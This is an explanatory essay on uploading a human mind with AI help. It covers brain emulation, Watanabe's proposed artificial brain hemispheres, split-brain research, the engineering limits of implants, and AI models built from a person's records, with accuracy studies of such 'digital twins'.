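# Uploading a human mind with the help of an artificial one: proposals, requirements and risks

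## What does it mean to upload a person with the help of an artificial mind?

Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from a brain to an artificial system, usually a computer. The resulting mind is called an upload. Nobody has ever uploaded a human being, but the idea has drawn neuroscientists, roboticists and philosophers for more than fifty years, mostly because of the hope that a person whose body is dying could go on living in a machine.

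Many of the proposals need an artificial mind to upload the person. It might be a conscious device joined to the living brain, an AI that builds a model of the person from letters and recordings, or a later, far more capable AI that reads a preserved brain.

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is sixty-one and has an untreatable cancer that has not reached her brain. She has perhaps a year to live and does not want to die. She also has thirty years of diaries and emails. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* concerns a patient much like her, called C, who uploads his consciousness after a similar diagnosis and whose body has since been buried. Before agreeing to an upload, Ruth would want to know whether C has survived. She would also want to learn a good deal about brains and computers.

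### Connectomes, emulations and simulations

A human brain contains tens of billions of neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and more than 100 trillion points of connection, by the count in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A neuron takes in signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own down a fibre called an axon. The junction where one neuron signals to another is a synapse. Learning changes the strength of synapses, so anyone who wants to copy a person's memories has to care about them. A map of every neuron in a brain or region, and of the synapses between them, is a connectome. (Some neuroscientists also use the word for coarser maps of how whole regions connect.)

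A connectome is a wiring diagram, so someone has to build a running model from it to produce thought or behaviour. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished two kinds of model. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail.

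They defined the difference mathematically. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ and a rule $f$ that turns the present state and the inputs $I$ into the next state, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$. A second rule $g$ turns the state into outputs, so that $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model with rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the brain if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, once each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the brain. No model could match a real brain perfectly, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the smallest error at the start grows until the model no longer behaves like the original. But brains are noisy anyway, and Ruth would not become someone else if a few of her neurons fired a moment late. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore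 suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrated the distinction between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could closely imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues add that an emulation can still be a poor one, because the term describes how a model works, and its accuracy has to be measured separately.

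The case that emulation is possible rests on the hypothesis that one could emulate a brain with little understanding of how it works as a whole. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is or how the whole produces intelligence. If the parts and rules are right, the higher functions should appear when the model runs. Sandberg and Bostrom conceded that some broader understanding would be necessary in practice, if only to know which data matter.

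### Two procedures

Scan-and-copy is uploading by imaging a brain, usually a dead one cut into thin slices, and running a model built from the images. If the pipeline that Zanichelli and colleagues describe for brain research were applied to Ruth, technicians would first record her neurons' activity while she was alive, because wiring alone does not show how readily each cell fires. After her death they would preserve her brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes would image every section. AI software would align the images and trace each neuron from one section to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. Modellers would then represent the neurons and synapses with equations, adjust the equations until the model reproduced the recordings, and connect the running model to a simulated or robotic body. Sandberg and Bostrom asked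 participants in a 2007 workshop how fine the scan would have to be. Most settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and on a model that included at least the firing of individual neurons and perhaps the chemistry inside them.

Gradual replacement swaps a living brain's neurons for artificial ones, a few at a time. The best-known version is in *After Life*, by Moravec (1989), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In it, a robot surgeon connected to a computer operates on a fully conscious patient. The surgeon's hand, covered in microscopic instruments, scans the top few millimetres of the brain and measures the signals passing through them. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and tunes it until its signals match those of the tissue. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the tissue and feed in the program's output instead, and she should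 notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the idle cells and moves down to the next layer. At the end, the skull is empty and the computer is running the whole mind. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient opens her eyes in a new body.

Moravec's surgeon checks each layer by comparing outputs, which is the test for a simulation. If every layer passes, the computer reproduces how the layers affect one another, and so emulates the brain at that rather coarse level of detail. Whether it also reproduces what went on inside each layer depends on how good the scan was, and the patient could not check this by pressing a button.

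Gradual replacement is attractive because there is no moment at which the patient plainly stops and a copy starts. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this but thought the method was an unlikely way to begin. The machinery would have to scan a living, changing brain while replacing the functions of the parts already removed, with connections finer than a thousandth of a millimetre. Anyone who could build such machinery could more easily use it to take apart and scan a dead brain.

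### From 1971 to the present

The physicist J. D. Bernal imagined in 1929 that people would replace their brain cells with synthetic ones without breaking the continuity of consciousness. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a city's computer stores its inhabitants' minds between lives. The pathologist George Martin made the first proposal in recognisably modern terms in 1971, and *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) reprints the passage. Martin assumed that advances in biology and engineering would one day allow a "read-out" of the information in brains preserved by cold, into computers far faster than neurons. The brains would stay preserved until then, a plan his title called an interim solution.

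Moravec's book *Mind Children*, the source of the robot surgeon, popularised the technical version at the end of the 1980s. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion computer instructions per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. They have since reached it. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote what Sandberg and Bostrom regard as the first careful analysis, and predicted that a full map of the connections in a human brain was only a few decades away. No such map exists yet, and Zanichelli and colleagues list complete synapse-level connectomes only for small animals such as the fruit fly.

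In 1994, the economist Robin Hanson looked at how copyable workers would affect an economy. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that microscopic robots would scan brains from within and that human intelligence would gradually move into machines, as Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* recounts. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report gave the field its vocabulary. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who took part in their workshop, went further than they did in *Killed by bad philosophy* (2010), presenting brain preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist later at Princeton, was much less hopeful. In a 2012 book, he pointed out that neurons also affect one another outside their synapses, and that if those effects matter, an upload might have to include every atom.

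Opinion on uploading now depends a good deal on where one asks. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, reports a dinner in Silicon Valley where, in one guest's paraphrase, the host told a table of AI workers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains at the McGovern Institute for Brain Research in Massachusetts, says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks.

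### What the artificial mind would do

An artificial mind could serve as the person's host. In an early sketch of this idea, *Souls in Silicon*, the novelist Pohl and the roboticist Moravec (1993) imagine a dying patient whose surgeons expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Computer experts then use micromanipulators to slide a fine comb of electrical contacts between the fibres. A computer worn as a helmet relays signals between the halves and at first only monitors them. As its model of the patient improves, it adds its own signals, first as an aid to memory and then as an auxiliary brain. When the organic brain fails, the computer takes over. Pohl and Moravec admitted that the corpus callosum does not directly reach some important regions, including the brainstem and the cerebellum. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has since proposed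 using the same site to connect a living hemisphere to an artificial one that would share consciousness with it. Ruth would have to accept an operation on a healthy brain while she was still well enough to survive it.

An AI acting as modeller would need no surgery. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* Moravec describes a portable computer, perhaps worn like eyeglasses, that watches and listens to its owner for years until it can predict her every response and fool her friends on the telephone. When she dies, it moves into a mechanical body and carries on with her life. Ruth does not have years for this, so her AI would work mainly from the diaries and emails. This is record-based reconstruction, and weak forms of it are already on sale. The biotech executive Martine Rothblatt argued in a 2014 book for "mindclones", conscious software versions of people, and MIT Technology Review's *Six wild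 ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes them as currently "available in unconscious formats". By the definitions above, a model made only from what Ruth wrote and said is a simulation, even if it talks convincingly.

An AI acting as engineer would do the work Martin left to the future. Ruth's brain is stored at her death, and a later AI, more capable than any human scientist, works out how to read it and bring her back. A 2026 essay, *planning for preservation in the age of ai*, argues for this approach and suggests that preserved people might expect rescue nearer to 2050 than to 2350. Its writer considers uploading a reasonably likely future technology. Nectome, a company that offers brain preservation, paid for the essay, which is a reason to treat the dates with care. The engineering AI would not need to be conscious, resemble Ruth or ever be part of her. Moravec's robot surgeon,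 which fully understands the brain's architecture, is the same kind of helper, working at the bedside.

### What "immortal" can mean

Ruth could still die as an upload. Moravec claimed that an upload could store copies of itself in many places, making permanent death "highly unlikely". If an accident destroyed the machine she was running on, someone could start a copy, but it would lack everything she had experienced since the backup. Pohl and Moravec jokingly promised their patient eternity for as long as he went on paying his utility bills. The joke is accurate, because an upload lives only while an operator, whoever runs its hardware and software, keeps it running. Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, doubts that a mind in a machine would escape the machine's own equivalents of suffering and death. So "immortal" can only mean a life with no fixed limit, one that ageing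 and disease do not end, though many other things could.

### What every version has to assume

Even that much assumes that someone can build the technology, that the result is conscious, and that the result is Ruth. These assumptions are separate, and Sandberg and Bostrom list them separately in a table of success criteria. In the table, an emulation can behave like one particular brain, have the kind of experiences that brain would have had, or be a true continuation of the original person. They did not think it obvious how these achievements relate to one another.

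The engineering assumption contains several smaller ones. A computer must be able to compute whatever the brain does that affects behaviour, and a large enough computer must be practical to build. Emulating the brain and a few parts of the body must be enough. There must also be a level of detail below which the finer workings make no difference, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following each atom because a laser has such a level, but a turbulent fluid does not. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like the fluid. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brains at the McGovern Institute, says that researchers have not agreed on how much detail is enough.

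The assumption about consciousness requires that the same experience can occur in different materials. Functionalists accept this because they think a mind depends on how a system is organised and what it does, whatever it is made of. Roger Penrose did not accept it. In his 1990 review of Moravec's book for The New York Review of Books, he suggested that the patient's awareness might fade layer by layer without her noticing.

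An upload might not be the same person as the original even if everything else succeeded. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a perfect material duplicate of a brain would meet all their criteria except possibly that of being the same person. Their test for that criterion is whether it would be rational for the original to care about the duplicate's future as her own. Catherine Liang, also at the McGovern Institute, calls it a catastrophic risk that the process might only copy a consciousness while the original person dies.

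The technical literature is useful to Ruth for the engineering and very little else. Sandberg and Bostrom set consciousness and identity aside, and so did Zanichelli and colleagues seventeen years later. Which assumption matters most depends on the helper she chooses. A modeller requires the least engineering but leaves the most doubt about whether the upload is conscious and whether it is Ruth. Preservation leaves the engineering to future people or machines whose abilities she can only guess at. A host device would require extraordinary surgery within the year, but only with this option would Ruth be alive and awake beside the machine, able to say what she was experiencing before she had to depend on it.

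## How would an artificial brain hemisphere carry a person across?

Masataka Watanabe, of the University of Tokyo's engineering school, has worked out an unusually detailed design for a device to host an uploaded mind. He rejects scan-and-copy because he thinks the person who wakes up in the machine is not the one who died. In a 2017 book in Japanese, and in *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (2022), he proposed joining each half of a living brain to an artificial hemisphere. The patient's consciousness would then already extend into the machine by the time her brain failed.

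### The procedure

Watanabe's engineers would start with the brains of people who have died. According to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, they would map the wiring with electron microscopes, as in scan-and-copy. The wiring would set the starting connections of a spiking neural network, a computer model whose artificial neurons signal with brief all-or-nothing pulses, as real neurons do. Images of dead tissue show which neurons connect but not exactly how strongly, so training would have to set the strengths. Watanabe suggests showing the network a lifetime's worth of video, and giving it a virtual body if it turns out to need one.

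The training would turn the network into a generative model, which Watanabe believes is the basis of consciousness. As MinD in a Device (2019), a company he co-founded, describes the idea, signals from the senses travel up through a series of levels, and the higher levels form an estimate of what is out there. The estimate travels back down as a prediction of what the senses should be receiving, and the difference between the prediction and the actual signals improves the next estimate. While a person is awake, her senses keep the model consistent with the world, but when she dreams, it runs without that correction.

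Watanabe's faculty page, the University of Tokyo's *WATANABE Masataka*, lists ways to check the network from outside, such as whether it recognises objects and whether its activity is as noisy as a mammal's. These checks could not establish that it was conscious, so he would also have someone connect half of her own brain to it and find out whether she saw what it saw. He expects a successful network to have a "neutral" consciousness, with nobody's memories in it. (What people would owe such a device is a question in its own right.)

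Surgeons would then cut the three bundles of fibres that join the two sides of the brain: the corpus callosum, which is by far the largest, and the anterior and posterior commissures. They would slide a thin chip into the gap, with electrodes on both faces and a coating of living tissue. The cut axons would grow onto the coating and attach to it. Ruth's left hemisphere would exchange signals with an artificial right hemisphere through one face of the chip, and her right hemisphere with an artificial left one through the other.

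Ruth would then spend her remaining time remembering. If consciousness spanned each pair, a memory of her wedding would come to mind in both the living half and the artificial half, and the artificial half would store it by mechanisms modelled on the brain's own. Electrical stimulation would bring up memories she did not happen to recall. Once the artificial halves had stored enough memories, the biological halves could be left to die from her illness. The artificial halves would keep working, and an operator would connect them to each other. MinD in a Device compared the death of the biological halves to a stroke that destroys one hemisphere while the patient lives on in the other. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, there might for a time be three conscious beings with some claim to be Ruth. Whether she would survive the process is a separate question.

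The upload would not be an emulation of Ruth by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, because its wiring would come from strangers and nobody would ever measure her synapses. Anything of hers in the upload would have had to pass through the chip.

### The evidence from split brains

The idea came from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures spreading from one side of the brain to the other. Most kept their memories and personalities intact. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, who later won a Nobel prize for the work, and his colleagues tested what each hemisphere could do alone. When they flashed a picture to the left of where a patient was looking, it reached only her right hemisphere. The left hemisphere usually controls speech, so she reported seeing nothing. Yet her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, could pick out the matching object by touch.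 Sperry concluded that the operation had left each patient with two separate streams of consciousness.

Watanabe concluded from this that a stream of consciousness can divide without anyone dying, and that each hemisphere can be conscious without the other. In OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the abstract of a talk in Okinawa, he described the intact brain as a "master-master" system for vision, in which each half produces its own side of the visual field and the fibres between them merge the two. If that is right, an artificial half with the right kind of activity might merge with a living one in the same way.

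Split-brain patients, however, rarely behave like two people. Some have an "alien hand". *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* gives the example of a patient who knows what she wants to wear while one of her hands reaches for something else. But such patients complain of a disobedient limb and do not report a second person inside them. *Hemispheric disparity theory* lists three claims that cannot all be true: that each person has one mind produced by one integrated brain, that the surgery creates two dissociated experiences, and that the patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry resolved the conflict by rejecting the third claim.

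Others have argued that split-brain patients still have a single consciousness. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, proposed a "switch" model, in which a single stream of consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres. Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, ran two experiments on whether a split-brain patient could combine what lay on either side of the point he was looking at. He could do it deliberately, but the automatic combining that happens in other people had stopped, and he had not noticed. They concluded that the surgery divides unconscious processing but leaves the conscious mind whole. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one patient, and other findings fit it less well. According to *A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025), patients can identify two things shown at once on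 opposite sides and still be unable to judge whether they are the same.

In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter took a position closer to Sperry's, arguing that some human beings have more than one conscious mind. She has since examined an argument for unity based on movement, in a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025). One of the two kinds of conflict that first suggested a divided mind tends to fade in the years after surgery, and some neuroscientists infer that the hemispheres still share information about movement and so share one consciousness. Schechter replies that such unity would be quite unlike what people usually mean by a unified consciousness. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) was written by researchers with differing views, and its co-authors,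 who include Pinto, Schechter and Bayne, agreed only that the evidence was too thin to decide between one stream of consciousness and two.

Watanabe doesn't need all of this argument. He needs each hemisphere to be capable of consciousness alone, and people who have survived losing a hemisphere are better evidence for that than split-brain patients are. But his proposal has a problem if Pinto and colleagues are right that consciousness stays whole after the corpus callosum is completely cut. Something else must then keep it whole, perhaps the connections deep in the brain that surgeons leave alone. An artificial hemisphere joined to Ruth only through the cut bundles would have none of those connections.

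Better support for him comes from an operation that was stopped early. According to UC Santa Barbara, a surgeon meant to cut a patient's whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander and colleagues, 2025) compares scans of this patient with scans of patients whose cuts were complete. The German research centre CRC 1451 (2025) reports that the remaining centimetre was enough to keep communication between the hemispheres normal, while the complete cuts disrupted it badly. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues) reports that in behavioural tests the patient performed as if his entire corpus callosum were intact.

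The corpus callosum matters, but a small part of it can perform the function of the whole, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a replacement. However, the patient had used the surviving fibres all his life, and they connected two halves of the same brain.

### Two hundred million contacts

Watanabe chose the fibre bundles because ordinary electrodes are bad at writing information into the brain. Surgeons usually place them in the grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies lie. Mark Histed and two colleagues reported in 2009 that a weak current there excites scattered neurons, some far from the electrode, rather than a cluster around its tip. In a bundle, each axon carries its own neuron's signals, so a chip with a contact for every axon could, in principle, send signals to and receive them from individual neurons.

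The spacing of those contacts follows from two numbers. StatPearls' *Neuroanatomy, Corpus Callosum* puts the number of fibres at about 200 million. For the area of the bundle in cross-section, Lancaster University's *Corpus callosum* gives 6.2 square centimetres, while Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, found an average of 6.9 in brain scans of 1,065 people. If $n$ axons cross an area $A$, each has an area of $A/n$ to itself, and contacts on a square grid must sit $\sqrt{A/n}$ apart. With 6.5 square centimetres, which is 650 million square micrometres, the spacing is

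$$d = \sqrt{\frac{6.5 \times 10^{8}}{2 \times 10^{8}}} \approx 1.8 \text{ micrometres},$$

or about the length of a bacterium. Other counts change this only a little. Rosen and Halgren's density of 370,000 axons per square millimetre gives a total of 260 million and a spacing of 1.6 micrometres. Riise and Pakkenberg (2011), in *Stereological estimation of the total number of myelinated callosal fibers*, counted an average of 138 million in ten Danish men. They left out axons without myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals, and even their figure would allow only about 2.2 micrometres.

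No brain implant comes close to what Watanabe's chip would require. The device in *A wireless subdural-contained brain-computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025), from Columbia University and its partners, rests on the surface of the brain and has its electrodes on a chip 50 micrometres thick. Watanabe's chip would need about 3,000 times as many electrodes and nearly 200,000 times as many channels. For writing signals to the brain, an earlier account of the Columbia design, *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (2024), lists 16,384 stimulation channels, and Watanabe's chip would need about 12,000 times as many. The Kawano Research Group in Japan makes needle electrodes just 5 micrometres wide to kill fewer neurons, but each would still cover several of Watanabe's contacts.

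Packing the contacts onto a chip may be the easier part. Some phone cameras already have 200 million light sensors less than a micrometre apart, made with the same kind of chip technology that Watanabe wants to use. Recording from axons is harder than sensing light, because each electrode must pick out one axon's signal from those of its neighbours. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that half the axons in the human corpus callosum are thinner than about 0.6 micrometres. At the density worked out above, nearly a hundred axons lie within 10 micrometres of any point on the chip. Each would have to form a tight seal with its own contact, or the signals would blur together.

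The chip would also produce heat. If each contact used a millionth of a watt, 200 million of them would use 200 watts, about ten times as much as the whole brain uses. Recording only whether each axon had fired in each millisecond would produce 200 billion bits of data per second.

The patient with the spared centimetre suggests that fewer connections might be enough. If his remaining strip was about a centimetre thick as well as a centimetre long, it contained about 37 million axons at Rosen and Halgren's density. A chip of that size would still need more than 500 times as many electrodes as the Columbia device, and they would have to be as close together as on a chip for the whole callosum, because only the area is smaller. Perhaps connecting a small sample of the axons would work, but the patient's case can't show this because his strip kept its full density of axons.

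### Would the axons grow back?

Axons in the adult human brain and spinal cord hardly regrow after a cut, which is why spinal injuries tend to be permanent. Scar tissue gets in the way, and molecules in the surrounding myelin inhibit growth. The living coating on Watanabe's chip is meant to give the axons something to grow towards. Yoshiho Ikeuchi's laboratory at the University of Tokyo has steered axons between two pieces of lab-grown brain tissue until they joined. The university's *Understanding the mechanisms of the human brain by building and connecting tissues* likens this connection to the corpus callosum. But that tissue is young and still growing, so the result may not apply to Ruth, who is sixty-one.

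Even perfect regrowth would do only half the job. Every axon in the corpus callosum belongs to a neuron on one side and ends on the other. After a cut, the part still attached to the cell body can survive, but the part beyond the cut dies within weeks. Ruth's left hemisphere would therefore keep the axons through which it sends signals across and lose the ones through which it receives them. If the survivors grew onto the chip, it could read from her brain. To write into her brain by the old routes, it would need fresh axons growing out of the coating, through several centimetres of white matter, to the neurons that the dead ones used to reach. (The chip could instead send pulses backwards along the surviving axons, but those would excite the neurons that send messages and not the ones that receive them.)

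Biohybrid implants, which contain living neurons as well as electronics, are the closest thing to such a coating. Science Corporation, a Californian start-up, has built one with tens of thousands of lab-engineered neurons, and Kowatek's *Implant made with living neurons connects to mouse brains* reports that these neurons form connections with the brains of mice. The hope is that similar implants will one day control millions of neurons individually without electrodes that pierce the brain. The implant's neurons grow in the right direction for Watanabe's purpose, but there are thousands of times too few of them, and new axons do not have to grow far in a mouse's small brain. In Ruth, axons growing at a millimetre a day, roughly the pace of a healing nerve in the arm, would need seven weeks to cover five centimetres.

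During those weeks she would be a split-brain patient, perhaps with an alien hand, and she would already be dying of cancer. Her surgeons would also have cut the posterior commissure, which most split-brain operations spare. It lies at the top of the brainstem and carries signals that help control the pupils and upward eye movements. If the axons then failed to attach, she would have suffered all this damage without any benefit.

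### Would the memories cross?

The memory step assumes that recalling something in one hemisphere can store it in the other. Some old evidence for this comes from rats. Around 1960, I. Steele Russell and Sidney Ochs taught rats to press a lever for food while a chemical silenced one half of the cortex, so that only the working half learned the habit. When both halves were working again, a single further trial was enough to pass the habit to the untrained half. That is encouraging, but pressing a lever is a very simple thing to remember, and the two halves of each rat's brain had grown up together.

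The memory of an event such as a wedding is harder to send. Rosen and Halgren estimated that only about 1,300 axons connect a typical area of the cortex with one in the opposite hemisphere, a fifth of the number that connect two areas within the same hemisphere. Using another group's tracing data, they got a figure of about 130. They suggest that detailed information travels either through the dense connections between neighbouring areas or through a few exceptionally strong long-distance ones. Someone with an intact brain may hardly notice this limit, because both her hemispheres were present at the wedding. An artificial hemisphere that was not there would have to build its memory of the wedding from whatever the biological one sent across.

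Where the signal is sparse, the artificial hemisphere would probably fill the gaps with plausible detail, because it is a network trained to predict its input. The diary model of Zanichelli and colleagues generates a fictional childhood in much the same way. Ruth might catch some of the mistakes while her own brain was alive, but afterwards there would be nothing to check them against.

Much of what makes her Ruth consists of dispositions and skills, such as her quick temper, her taste in jokes and her ease on a bicycle, rather than memories she can recall. Some of these depend on the cerebellum and other regions that the artificial hemispheres do not replace. If Ruth's left hemisphere controls her speech, as in most people, the artificial left hemisphere would have only her right one to learn from, so its command of language would have to come largely from its training on other material.

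Triggering memories with electrical stimulation could save time, but electrodes in the grey matter would cause the scatter that Histed found, and Watanabe's own reason for avoiding such electrodes would apply here too. Without stimulation, Ruth would have to do the remembering herself. At one recollection a minute, sixteen hours a day for a year, she would make about 350,000 recollections, or sixteen for each day she has lived. She would have less than a year, though, because the surgery and regrowth would take up part of it.

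### The company, the grant and the flies

Watanabe founded MinD in a Device in Tokyo in December 2018 with Tsubasa Nakamura, who had managed projects at Toyota. The company aimed to upload human consciousness within twenty years, by about 2038. Its early business plan was to develop AI based on generative models, starting with fields such as the reading of medical scans, and it had already partnered with Fujitsu and Nagoya University. In 2022 Watanabe told Research Features that the hardware might be ready in "a decade or so" if all went well, and that the main challenge would be tuning the network until it behaved like a mammal's brain. In an interview with Tada (2022) the same year, he said he hoped to have the interface within twenty years, by about 2042, which is later than the company's target for the whole procedure.

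The Japanese government has since funded him to study the ethics of uploading. His grant, recorded in KAKEN's *Dystopia ethics*, is worth 40.43 million yen and runs from April 2024 to March 2027. It pays for research into how his procedure would affect people's identity and society, not for building the device. The grant is part of a wider project led by Koji Ota, a researcher at the University of Tsukuba, and described in *Dystopia Ethics* from MEXT, Japan's education and science ministry. The project's other groups study brain-to-brain communication, the growing of human tissue and the philosophy of the self.

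Watanabe's laboratory has begun with the fruit fly. The University of Tokyo's *研究業績* ("research achievements") lists two conference papers from 2025 in which Watanabe and two colleagues trained a network based on the mapped wiring of the fly's visual system, as he proposes to do with human wiring. In one paper, they trained the network to reproduce its own input, and certain cells came to respond to movement in particular directions, as the same cells do in a real fly. In the other, the network learned to predict its next visual input.

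This is a fair trial of the first step on a very small brain. Watanabe told Tada that the procedure would have to be tried on animals before people, and that he then meant to try it on himself. His laboratory's recent papers include no experiment that joins an animal's hemisphere to an artificial one.

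## Could an AI rebuild a person from the records they leave?

Ruth could begin a record-based reconstruction today. People have been making models of themselves and others from records for well over a decade, and researchers have now measured how well such models predict what a particular person will say.

### Mindfiles and mindclones

Martine Rothblatt's Terasem Movement Foundation runs one of the longest attempts to do this. Volunteers store photographs, writings and answers to questions about themselves in a "mindfile". The experiment is meant to test whether future software could turn a detailed enough mindfile into a conscious analogue of the person, which Rothblatt calls a mindclone, and whether the mindclone could then live in a new body, grown or manufactured. Rothblatt (2015) predicted in *Human Rights for Cyberconscious Beings* that a mindclone would not feel it had died when the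 person's body did, but would miss the body as an amputee misses a limb, and would adjust.

The best-known product so far is Bina48, a talking robot head from 2010 that imitates Rothblatt's wife, Bina. The hypotheses concern software that nobody has written, so Bina48's shortcomings are not evidence against them, and it is hard for the experiment to prove them wrong.

### Making a model of yourself

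*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how Alexey Turchin, who writes about life extension, built a model of himself with an existing large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The term "sideloading" comes from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying father makes a model of himself to help his son after he dies. In sideloading, the person being modeled is still alive and can correct the model.

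Turchin left the language model unchanged and put information about himself into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. He recommends starting with a list of at least 100 facts, preferably 500, ranked by how well they predict the person's behaviour. Native language and place of birth rank high, while the name of his literature teacher ranks low because he thinks of it only when someone asks. A second file holds longer-term memories, mostly fifteen years of diaries, which the software can search for material relevant to a question. A third holds chat logs as examples of his style. About thirty rules require the model to play Turchin and to write out his thoughts and actions as well as his words.

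He tested each version with standard questions about his kindergarten, his university and particular friends, and showed samples to two people who knew him. When a fact was wrong he added facts, and when the tone was wrong he added a rule, such as "be less rude". After about a month he estimated that the model got 70% of the facts right and 20% of what he called the "vibe", and produced almost no original ideas. These estimates are rough, and he was judging a model of himself that he had built. He also noticed that someone who talks to his own model for long enough may start to talk like it, which would make the model seem to improve when it hasn't.

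The model portrayed him as cruder than he is, probably because of stereotypes about his age and nationality, and invented memories of vulgar acts to match. It sometimes stopped playing him when a question was hard and answered like an ordinary AI assistant.

The main alternative is fine-tuning, or training the model further on a person's own words. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues did this with the works of Daniel Dennett. Turchin and Sitelew report that experts could tell Dennett's answers from the model's more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not. Ruth's family would be in the position of the experts. Turchin preferred a prompt because he could read it, edit it and move it to a better model later.

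### Colleagues as software

In 2026 programmers began to package people as "skills", which are folders of written instructions that an AI agent loads when a task requires them. Zhou Tianyi, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill on 30 March after four hours' work, according to ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026). His slogan welcomed users to "Digital Life 1.0". At a gaming media company in Shandong, staff can put routine questions to an AI version of a colleague who resigned. He agreed to this, and someone at the company admitted that the AI version was not as smart as he was.

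*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a "skill" from chat logs, emails and documents supplied by a user. The skill contains one file on how a person works and another on how they communicate. If the user objects that "he would not say that", the software records the situation, the wrong reply and the right one, and rebuilds the skill. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill is a faithful model of anyone. *CounterPersona* (2026) lists a similar project whose name, Immortal-Skill, suggests a bolder claim.

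### How well do the models predict people?

In the first large test, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test and played games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's answers were. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it predict that person's answers. In the paper's original version, the model matched participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

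Park and colleagues have since rerun the predictions with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and added a condition in which the model also receives the person's other survey answers.

| Method of predicting a person's survey answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| AI with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| AI with the interview | 69.4% |
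| AI with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The 85% figure is less impressive beside this table, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same scale (59.3 divided by 79.5) without any knowledge of the individual. The newer model closes half the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency when given the interview, and two-thirds when also given the other survey answers.

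The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with the most information was off by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. What people say about themselves in an interview may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake, and a diary could have the same weakness.

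*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results. It tested "digital twins", language models prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions, in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, measured by how close they came to the person's on each scale. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and models given no information about the person scored 73.4%. Across people, the correlation between a twin's answer and its human's averaged 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

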